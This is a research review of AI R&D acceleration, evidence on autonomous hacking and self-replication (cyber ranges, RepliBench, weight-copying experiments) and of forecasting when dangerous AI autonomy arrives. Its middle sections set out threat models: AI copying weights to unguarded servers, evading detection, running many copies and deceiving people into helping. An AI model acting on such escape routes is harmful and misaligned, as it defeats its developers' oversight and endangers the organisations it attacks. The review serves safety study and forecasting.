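Newer models explain only part of the contrast between NanoGPT and TasteVal, because Opus 4.8 was tested on both. On TasteVal it was 84% as efficient as the best expert attempts, at perhaps a thirtieth of the price, but on NanoGPT it fell behind people after $3,300 of spending.

The starting points were very different. TasteVal's tasks are new and begin with a deliberately weak solution, so plenty of ordinary improvements are available. On NanoGPT, the agents started from code that people had improved 77 times, with some help from AI, so few easy improvements (the low apples in the apple-picking model) were left.

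Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for original ideas and found no component that was new to the literature. They found none in the experts' submissions either. TasteVal therefore shows that models can combine and adjust known methods efficiently enough to beat an expert in 40 GPU hours. The same skill achieves much less on a problem where people have already tried the known methods.

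The studies also count different resources. TasteVal's efficiency figure covers only GPU time, so a model can reason for any length of time between experiments without penalty. METR counts the dollar cost of every token and experiment. An agent with one GPU and a fixed allowance must choose its experiments carefully, whereas METR's agents had 32 GPUs and little reason to conserve them.

### Does experiment compute prevent runaway progress?

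AI could make research labour abundant long before labs have much more compute for experiments. Progress might then speed up enormously or hardly at all, depending on how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, and labs respond by using 2% more thinking per experiment, σ is 2. A standard formula for the rate of progress is

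Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ,

where K is experiment compute and L is labour, and both start at 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = √(KL). The table shows what happens when labour grows and experiment compute doesn't.

| Elasticity of substitution | Progress with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times as fast | 2.0 times | 2 times |
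| 1 | 3.2 times as fast | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times as fast | 30 times | No limit |

Those who expect a bottleneck think the elasticity is well below 1. Methods that work on small models often fail on large ones, so a lab has to test them at scale. METR points out that learning whether a change to pre-training helps a frontier model may take millions of dollars of training. With an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited supply of perfect researchers would only double the pace.

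Thinking could replace an experiment if a model could predict the result. Jaffe and Sherburn tested models' predictions on 1,173 experiments. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess, which repeats the previous score, and the limit set by random variation. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. This progress is much slower than the growth in experimental efficiency, and it supports the view that experiments will remain necessary for some years.

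The main reply is that AI can make experiments more productive as well as making labour cheaper. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the labour makes progress 1.8 times as fast. If better choices also make each experiment worth 2.3 of the original ones, as Opus 5.5's choices did on TasteVal, progress becomes 3.7 times as fast, and the ceiling on the speed-up from adding labour rises from 2 to 4.6. That ceiling would keep rising as long as experimental taste improved. But TasteVal's experiments run on one GPU, and there is no direct evidence that the same gains carry over to the largest training runs.

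Jaffe and Sherburn use a model, by Cunningham and other economists, of when AI progress could sustain itself. For that to happen, research effort has to rise by about 17% for each point that AI gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using reported productivity gains, the economists estimated that it rises by only about 9%. Their estimate left out experimental taste, which since December 2025 has made experiment compute about 16% more effective per point. If taste is included, a fully automated lab would pass the threshold for most of the values that the economists consider plausible.

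The result depends heavily on full automation, so whether compute prevents runaway progress depends partly on how much of the research still needs people. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only under the more favourable half of those values, and under none of them once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

### Acceleration at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

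Evidence from inside the labs could help settle the dispute, since it covers large training runs as well as small ones. The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

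The main published figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

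The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier models may have been scored too low, which would make later progress look too fast. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the higher figure could be right. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that including recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

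A faster trend doesn't by itself show that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration it found in April 2026 to reasoning models, a change of method that people introduced. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation at Anthropic and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR had no decisive evidence for that share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. AI systems had not yet done major training work on their own.

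If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, and growth in training compute did not speed up, so algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain. With an elasticity of 1 and equal weights for labour and experiments, the required gain in labour is the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises it to perhaps 10 times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

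In informal polls, some Anthropic staff reported a 12-fold gain, but METR gave these answers little weight. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. This estimate is a lower bound, so it is consistent with Cotra's figure but does not confirm it.

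The estimate also bears on the elasticity, because with a value of 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of labour could make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. Either thinking substitutes for experiments more easily than that value implies, or AI has made the experiments themselves more productive. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgement, so outsiders can't check the part of the study that matters most for this dispute.

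Google, by contrast, reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its own research in its October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic may have gone further in using AI for research, and the two companies may also define acceleration differently. METR's estimate mostly reflects tasks with clear answers, and on tasks from staff at OpenAI and Google, agents do far worse than benchmarks suggest.

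Google's position has since become less clear. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. His interview remark is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, and it doesn't necessarily contradict the October finding. AI could do much of a lab's coding and debugging without raising its overall pace if experiments or human decisions still took as long as before.

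## Which of these limits hold back dangerous autonomy

To do serious harm on its own, an AI system needs the abilities for only one way of doing it. Exponential search, compounding errors, inverse scaling and missing information hold back some of those abilities much more than others.

### Five routes and the abilities they need

Network intrusion means breaking into computers and moving through a network to steal data or money, or to take control of machines. The intruder has to find weaknesses, combine them over many steps and, in a long campaign, avoid detection.

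Self-replication means copying a model's weights (its learned numbers) and the software that runs them onto machines its operators don't control. The system also needs money or stolen computing power, and its copies have to survive attempts to remove them.

Speeding up AI development requires choosing problems, running experiments and interpreting the results. Influencing people requires persuading or deceiving them, sometimes over months. Acting in the physical world requires robots, or people willing to do the work.

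| Route | Ability | Evidence on returns to compute | Does a known limit apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | Finding and combining weaknesses | Good, with success still rising at tens of millions of tokens | Not at the budgets tested |
| Network intrusion | Avoiding notice for weeks | Almost none | Probably, because intruders get little feedback on whether anyone has noticed them |
| Self-replication | Copying a model to a weakly defended machine | Newer models do far better, but nobody has isolated the effect of compute | No longer a firm one |
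| Self-replication | Finding suitable machines and keeping copies running | Little | Partly, because suitable hardware is scarce and defenders respond |
| AI development | Improving a method that has a clear score | Good at first, then weak once the easy gains are gone | Partly, because experiments need compute and time |
| AI development | Choosing problems worth solving | Little, though newer models do better | Yes, because feedback is slow and scarce |
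| Influencing people | Persuading strangers | Weak for larger models, better for training on people's reactions | Partly, because models know little about their audience |
| Physical action | Operating robots | Good where data exist | Yes, because data are scarce and physical events take time |

The routes can also support one another. A system can use stolen money to rent computing power, and a persuasive system can get a person to do physical work. A limit on one route therefore matters less if another route can supply what is missing.

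### Network intrusion

The evidence is best for hacking, because the tests have clear outcomes and AISI has run them with large token budgets. The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, which are short hacking tasks where the goal is to find a hidden piece of text. McFadyen and colleagues analysed how ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 performed on 71 of these challenges. At the limit of 50 million tokens, all ten were still improving by more than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. Hacking and FrontierMath also showed the largest growth in reach from one generation of models to the next.

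AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that models released from November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. Earlier models usually levelled off quickly because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from failures. In AISI's example, a model's success rate might rise from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. That would be about 18 percentage points per tenfold increase, more than the average gain on FrontierMath.

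Better software around a model can have the same effect as a larger budget. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an improved set of tools and instructions needed only 13% of the tokens that the ordinary set-up used to reach a 25% success rate. An attacker who made the same improvement would get the benefit of nearly eight times the budget without buying more tokens.

A cyber range is a harder test in which the agent has to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. Folkerts and colleagues at AISI (March 2026) used two, one with 32 steps and one with 7. Scores rose linearly with the logarithm of the token budget and did not level off. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised scores by up to 59%, an elasticity of at most about 0.2.

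Newer models made a much bigger difference than larger budgets. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step range, The Last Ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and the other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

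With these later results, McFadyen and colleagues did find plateaus. Three of five models were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability at a low score. Mythos levelled off at a high score, partly because it had few steps left to complete. It still failed to finish in four of its ten attempts, so extra tokens had probably stopped helping the attempts that went wrong. Starting again would help more, because three independent attempts with a 60% chance of success each give a 94% chance of at least one success.

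Both ranges were small networks without active defences, and the agent started with access to them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports results from a much harder range, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

The agents were given only a goal, to gain administrative control of the company's research computers. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Under the 50-million-token limit AISI used for its short challenges,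 more than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs would have counted as failures.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. The five hours in the headline can't be typical if the median time was over 15 hours.

AISI lists many reasons for caution. It had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. One important Windows protection was off, the software lacked recent updates, and there were no real users or cloud services. A configuration error also let the agents reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, a stage AISI had meant them to complete. The result is strong evidence that models can move through a fairly well-secured network on their own, but it provides no evidence about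 whether a competent security team would have noticed and stopped them within 15 hours.

### How fast hacking ability is growing

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon in cybersecurity was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. AISI's newest estimates of the doubling time range from 40 to 91 days, depending on the token budget.

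Other groups have found similar rates. In a study that used ten professional security experts, Lyptus Research estimated that AI offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024 (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). For software tasks, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results.

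The latest estimates, which show the fastest progress, are also the hardest to check. In May 2026, AISI's suite had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. For nearly two-thirds of the suite's tasks, the human times were experts' estimates. Mythos completed all six long tasks on every attempt, even with 2.5 million tokens, so the suite could no longer show how long a task had to be before Mythos started to fail. These problems leave the exact rate of progress uncertain, but they give little reason to think it has been slow.

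### Attacks on real organisations

Reports of real attacks show how much of this ability carries over to defended networks. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes what the agency had seen since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined software designed for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October.

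The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run at scale. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools provided no capability that a typical attacker lacked. They were also noisy and easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier. It judged that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

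Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's chief executive had warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that AI was helping companies find far more flaws in their software, but that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit flaws at a correspondingly higher rate. The two statements are compatible because attackers can use AI more often without breaking in much more often, especially if they are still trying familiar methods on organisations that have fixed the weaknesses those methods exploit.

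These attacks are weaker evidence of dangerous autonomy than the ranges, because people started them, but they are better evidence of which abilities attackers find useful. Speed, thoroughness and low cost were enough to cause a noticeable rise in attacks without any new technique. Those three advantages are also the ones that extra inference compute brings most directly.

The attacks that the NCSC described in November predate the Zero Energy results, which suggest that future attacks could be more sophisticated. The agency responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, since automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

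### Self-replication

A company can switch off an AI system that runs only on its own computers. Copies on many other machines would be much harder to remove. AISI's benchmark RepliBench separately tests the abilities a system would need to make such copies itself, including passing an identity check to open an account, buying computing power and copying weights to a new machine.

AISI reports that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Models were best at the early stages, which involve obtaining money and computing power, but they still had trouble setting up copies on new machines and keeping access to them. AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously.

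RepliBench scores can overstate how reliably a model succeeds. In the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. A model needs only a 7% chance of success per attempt to meet that standard. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, found that models struggled to remember earlier work and make decisions when several agents had to cooperate.

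Testing the abilities separately also leaves out the difficulty of combining them. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process. An agent had to break into a server, copy a model of about 119 gigabytes onto it, and get that model to answer requests. Claude and GPT models can't copy their own weights, which stay on their developers' computers, so they copied an open Qwen model.

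The results for three generations of Claude show how the obstacle moved. The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused.

| Stage reached | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took full control of the server | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Copied the weights | 22% | 86% | 97% |
| Started the copy | 11% | 70% | 94% |
| Copy answered requests | 6% | 16% | 81% |

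All three Opus models could break into this easy target, but Opus 4 usually failed to move the files, and Opus 4.5 usually failed to get the copy working. Opus 4.6 usually completed both steps, which are ordinary jobs for a system administrator and produce errors that the agent can see and correct. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy. GPT-5.4 did in 33% of runs, though it refused more than half the time.

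Small open models can replicate themselves too. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single GPU, succeeded in 33% of runs. In one demonstration, it received a single prompt and spread to three more machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, ending with copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The larger Qwen3.5-122B failed most often when one agent had to hand the job to another. Failures after the handoff typically came from full context windows or file transfers that timed out.

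A successful demonstration doesn't mean that copies would spread indefinitely. In separate tests of the first, second and third links of a chain, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19%, 9% and 6% of runs. At those rates, three links in a row would succeed about once in 1,000 tries. The population of copies grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before someone removes it. To pass that threshold, a copy needs at least 17 attempts on suitable machines at a 6% success rate, or two at an 81% success rate.

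A shortage of suitable machines limits self-replication more than time does. Each replication in the experiment took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically need about 10 days to detect an intruder, according to an estimate that Air and colleagues cite. Every target had one easy weakness, no defences and enough GPU memory to run the model, and the agent knew its address. Few servers on the internet meet those conditions. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers with GPUs that a model can reach and break into, but they didn't test that step.

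To escape, a leading model would also have to steal its own weights from a company that guards them, then find far more powerful hardware than a small model needs. The evidence is therefore strongest for small open models that a person releases deliberately. As those models improve and need less hardware, more machines become suitable targets.

### The case for a long delay

The best argument for a delay is that a real campaign by an unaided AI would be much longer than any of these tests and would leave less room for mistakes. Success in 12 out of 12 runs is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% (the lower 95% confidence limit). Because small errors compound over long chains of steps, an agent with that success rate would break into ten similar networks in a row only 8% of the time, compared with 90% for an agent with a 99% success rate. Twelve runs are too few to show which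 rate is closer to the truth.

The longer an agent has to avoid detection, the more likely it is to be caught, even if it makes no mistakes. If defenders had a 1% chance of finding it on any given day, it would have about a 16% chance of staying undetected for six months. The ranges hardly tested this, since nobody was looking for the agents.

In a long campaign, the agent also has to make judgements without feedback. It might have to decide whether a valuable file is real or bait, whether a quiet network means that nobody has noticed the intrusion, or whether to act now or wait. It may not find out that it chose wrongly until defenders shut it out. More reasoning could help, but it can't supply the missing facts, and without a verifier it can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Models' weak results on METR's judgement tasks suggest that these decisions will remain harder than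 the technical steps.

Finally, some plans need physical means. Copies of a model depend on chips, electricity and maintenance that people provide. To survive open conflict with people, an AI would have to control much of that supply, and robotics is still short of data. Theft, sabotage and extortion over a network don't require such control, so the physical limit delays the most extreme outcomes more than it delays serious harm.

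### The case against a long delay

At most technical steps of an intrusion, an agent can check whether its attempt worked, for example whether a password was accepted or an exploit gave it control. It can therefore try something, see the result and try again, much as a programmer uses tests. This feedback helps explain why success keeps rising with larger token budgets. But it doesn't show whether anyone has detected the agent, so the good results on cyber ranges may not extend to long covert campaigns.

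People can also supply what the AI lacks. The attackers in the NCSC's account provided motives, accounts and access to models, and left the searching to their agents. AISI notes that human guidance could have improved the Zero Energy results. AISI also found that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable experimental protocol if they used AI models as well as the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Novices could also complete hard laboratory tasks with advice from a model.

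If a person knowingly helps an AI system, the problem is misuse rather than dangerous autonomy, but helpers don't have to know whom they are working for. An AI system could hire a contractor or deceive an employee into opening an account. AISI also reports that people increasingly trust AI agents with high-stakes actions such as transferring assets, and an agent doesn't have to break into a system that its users have already given it access to.

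### How far repeated attempts help

The third reply is that an attacker can retry. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 2% and n = 100, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. An agent that fails 98% of the time can therefore still be dangerous. If each attempt cost $168, as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy did, all 100 would cost $16,800, which is very little for an organised criminal group.

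Attackers can also choose how much to spend on each attempt. Irregular recommends measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In AISI and Irregular's tests, this cost first fell as the budget per attempt grew, because very short attempts rarely succeeded, and then rose, because the extra tokens mostly went to attempts that had already gone wrong. An attacker who ends each unsuccessful attempt near the budget where the cost per success is lowest, then starts again, gets more successes for the same money.

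The 87% figure assumes that attempts are independent, but real failures are often correlated. If a target has no weakness that the model can find, the hundredth attempt will fail for the same reason as the first. The table shows the chance of breaking into one randomly chosen target with 100 attempts. In every row, a single attempt succeeds 2% of the time on average.

| Why the average is 2% | At least one success in 100 attempts |
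|---|---|
| Every attempt on every target has an independent 2% chance | 87% |
| Half of the targets give way to 4% of attempts, the rest to none | 49% |
| A tenth of the targets give way to 20% of attempts, the rest to none | 10% |
| One target in 50 gives way every time, the rest never | 2% |

An attacker who doesn't care who the victim is can avoid much of this problem by trying 100 different targets once each. The chance of at least one success is then 87% in every row, if the targets' defences are unrelated. Many organisations use the same software and security products, so their defences are not fully unrelated. Shared software can also help the attacker, because a method that works once may work on thousands of networks.

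Retrying also becomes less useful when a failure has consequences. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability q of alerting defenders who then end the campaign for good. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance of ever succeeding is only

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success (p = 2%), an attacker who keeps trying until an alarm ends the campaign has a 67% chance of succeeding when one failure in 100 raises the alarm, 17% when one in ten does, and 2% when every failure does. Detection would therefore make the noisy attacks that the NCSC described much less likely to succeed against an alert organisation, but would hardly affect them against one that isn't watching.

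Running several copies raises the chance that at least one remains undetected. If one copy has a 16% chance of remaining undetected for six months, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 20 independent copies will. The true figure would be lower, because defenders who find one copy learn what to look for, and copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

Weak reliability delays some harms much less than others. Criminals can fail against hundreds of companies and still profit from the next one. A model trying to escape its developer has a single target, and after one failed attempt the developer can switch it off, study what it did and fix the weakness.

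## How weak returns change forecast dates

To turn a returns curve into a date, a forecaster needs to know how far the success rate still has to rise, how much each tenfold increase in compute raises it, and how fast compute is growing.

### From slope to date

A gain of one percentage point is much harder to achieve at 98% than at 50%, so it helps to measure success in log-odds. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p), where p is the success rate. A 5% success rate has log-odds of −2.9, 50% has 0 and 80% has 1.4, so going from 5% to 80% is a gain of about 4.3 units.

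Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute adds s units, and effective compute grows by a factor of g every year. The number of years needed is

4.3 / (s × log₁₀ g).

With weak returns of 0.5 units, the climb takes 8.7 tenfold increases. With strong returns of 2 units, it takes 2.2.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | 0.5 units per tenfold increase | 1 unit | 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|
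| 2-fold | 29 years | 14 years | 7.2 years |
| 4-fold | 14 years | 7.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 12-fold | 8.0 years | 4.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 144-fold | 4.0 years | 2.0 years | 1.0 year |

The 12-fold row uses Epoch AI's early-2025 estimate. Growth would be 4-fold if training compute kept rising at the estimated pace but algorithms stopped improving. The 144-fold row represents progress at twice the 12-fold pace, which means two 12-fold increases (12 × 12) in the same period.

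Weak returns also lengthen the period in which an ability is unreliable but still dangerous. An attacker who can retry easily may need a success rate of only 2%. If compute grows 12-fold each year, going from 2% to 80% takes about 2.4 years with strong returns and 9.8 years with weak ones. The danger could therefore start almost ten years before the forecast date for reliable performance.

Much of the earlier progress barely changes the test score. Going from 0.1% to 5% is a gain of 4.0 in log-odds, nearly as much as going from 5% to 80%, but on a 50-question test the number of correct answers would rise only from about zero to two or three. Scores that stay near zero are therefore poor evidence that returns are weak.

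For long-range forecasts, an error in the growth rate matters more than an error in the starting level. Kwa and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. A horizon of one month is about eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at one doubling every 218 days. If o1's true horizon were half as long, models would reach the one-month horizon 218 days later. If horizons doubled twice as fast, they would reach it 2.4 years earlier.

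### The first route to open

An AI system can't follow a dangerous route until it has every ability the route requires, so the route opens when the slowest of these arrives. The risk begins when the first route opens. If t(r, i) is the date when part i of route r becomes possible, the risk begins at

T = min over r of [ max over i of t(r, i) ].

The dates in this example are invented.

| Route | Parts | Route opens |
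|---|---|---|
| Quick thefts from companies | Breaking in (2027), moving the money (2028) | 2028 |
| Self-replication | Copying a model (2027), finding machines to run it (2030) | 2030 |
| A long covert campaign | Breaking in (2027), staying hidden for months (2036) | 2036 |
| Physical action | Planning (2029), operating robots (2038) | 2038 |

The risk begins in 2028, when quick thefts become possible. The date would be the same if AI didn't learn to stay hidden until 2050, because quick thefts don't require it. Even a long delay to quick thefts, the fastest route, would have a limited effect. If AI couldn't move the stolen money until 2035, the risk would begin in 2030 with self-replication.

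A bottleneck delays the start of the risk only if every early route depends on it. If all four routes also required good judgement about when to act, and AI systems lacked it until 2034, the risk would begin in 2034. People could shorten such a delay by supplying the missing ability themselves.

The forecast date also depends on how severe a harm must be to count. A forecaster interested only in AI systems taking control from people would leave out quick thefts, and perhaps self-replication too if copies alone didn't give the systems control. That leaves fewer ways to cause a harm that counts without passing through a bottleneck, so weak returns on stealth or robotics can delay the worst outcomes by years without delaying the first serious ones.

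Forecasts are uncertain, so it is better to combine probabilities than single dates. Suppose a route has four parts, each with an independent 80% chance of being possible by 2030. The chance that the whole route is open by then is 0.8⁴, or 41%. With five such routes, the chance that at least one is open is 93%. If all five share one of their four parts, that chance falls to 78%, and adding more routes could never raise it above 80%. Forecasters will therefore tend to put the danger too late if they consider only one route, and too early if they treat routes that share parts as independent.

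### How earlier plateaus ended

The formula for dates assumes a constant slope, but several recent plateaus ended much sooner than that assumption would have predicted. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of the benchmark. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%.

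| Test | Earlier score | Later score | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 6.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2, contest winner | 24.0% (2025) | 91.3% (2026) | 3.5 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 1.5% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 5.6 |

With 12-fold growth and a slope of 2, the gain on FrontierMath would have taken about three years, but it took 14 months. Growth in effective compute at the 2025 rate explains this alone only if the slope was above 5. More likely, developers also found better training methods and let models use more inference compute.

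ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, up from 1.5% for Opus 4.8. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) lists Fable 5.2's 81.2% as the best result so far on the standard set-up.

Part of the original plateau came from how the models were tested. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. Sol then solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the standard set-up.

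The set-up still affects how well stronger models score. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. On the standard set-up, extra reasoning also lowered the cost because Astra needed fewer moves. It scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7% for about $26,000 at maximum effort.

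These examples are not a fair sample of plateaus. Benchmark designers choose problems that people can solve but current models can't, and labs then work hard on them. A computer can also check the answers or outcomes in all three tests. The results are good evidence that a low score on a checkable problem may not last two years, but much weaker evidence about tasks like staying hidden in a network or choosing a research problem.

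MIRI compared models released in successive half-years and found that the benefit of more tokens flattened out in every period. Newer models scored higher at the same budget and usually levelled off at a larger one, except on a test of reasoning over long documents. The gain from each additional token showed no consistent upward trend across periods. Most of these tests consist of fairly short questions, so the result doesn't conflict with the continuing gains in AISI's hacking tests. It suggests that users can't rely on raising an old model's token budget indefinitely.

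Plateaus caused by missing information seem to last longer too. Newer models have barely improved on HealthBench, and weather forecasts are still limited to about two weeks. AI forecasters should therefore identify a plateau's cause before estimating how long it will last. If models can check their own work and the plateau comes from the test's restrictions, it may end with the next release. If the necessary feedback doesn't exist, the plateau could last until someone finds a way to collect it.

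### If growth in compute slows

Slower growth in compute would delay every ability that depends on it, including those with strong returns. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown would delay longer time horizons.

In their model, the time horizon, Y, depends on effective compute. Algorithms improve through experiments, so their progress depends on how much compute labs spend on experiments. New ideas also get harder to find. After a while, algorithms improve at a fixed multiple, m, of the growth rate of experiment compute. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, then

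growth of Y = ε × (1 + m) × growth of compute,

where ε is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to effective compute. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that ε was constant. Halving the growth of compute would therefore halve the growth of time horizons.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for m. Together these give a factor of 0.89, so horizons should grow almost as fast as compute. At OpenAI, horizons and compute did grow at nearly the same rate.

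The evidence for a constant ε comes mostly from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in training compute but use the same methods. A single slope fitted the results well across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, but the curve showed some signs of flattening at the top.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than the trend suggests.

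A slowdown delays distant milestones most because more of the remaining progress happens after it begins. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 comes one year late, and one due at the start of 2032 comes four years late. Weaker returns would lengthen these delays. When Whitfill and colleagues let ε fall as compute grew, the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

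Time horizons have since grown much faster than the projected trend. A one-month horizon in 2029 implies a one-week horizon in about 2028, but the best models METR measured reached roughly a working week in autumn 2026, before any slowdown. With ε at 0.454, 12-fold annual growth in effective compute lengthens horizons only about threefold a year, while METR's latest trend is tenfold a year. Either returns have improved since the models used to estimate ε, or effective compute is growing more than 12-fold a year.

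A slowdown would also cause a shorter delay under the faster trend, because less progress would remain when it began. That trend would bring a one-month horizon in mid-2027 and a one-year horizon in about May 2028. If growth halved at the start of 2028, the one-year horizon would come only about five months late. Naam's evidence that performance on real work lags increasingly behind benchmarks is a reason to expect a longer delay for useful research ability, since more of that progress would remain when the slowdown began.

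The model also assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute, which rules out a runaway improvement in software driven by AIs doing research. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%. Large numbers of capable AI researchers could matter much more, and METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress suggests that they may.

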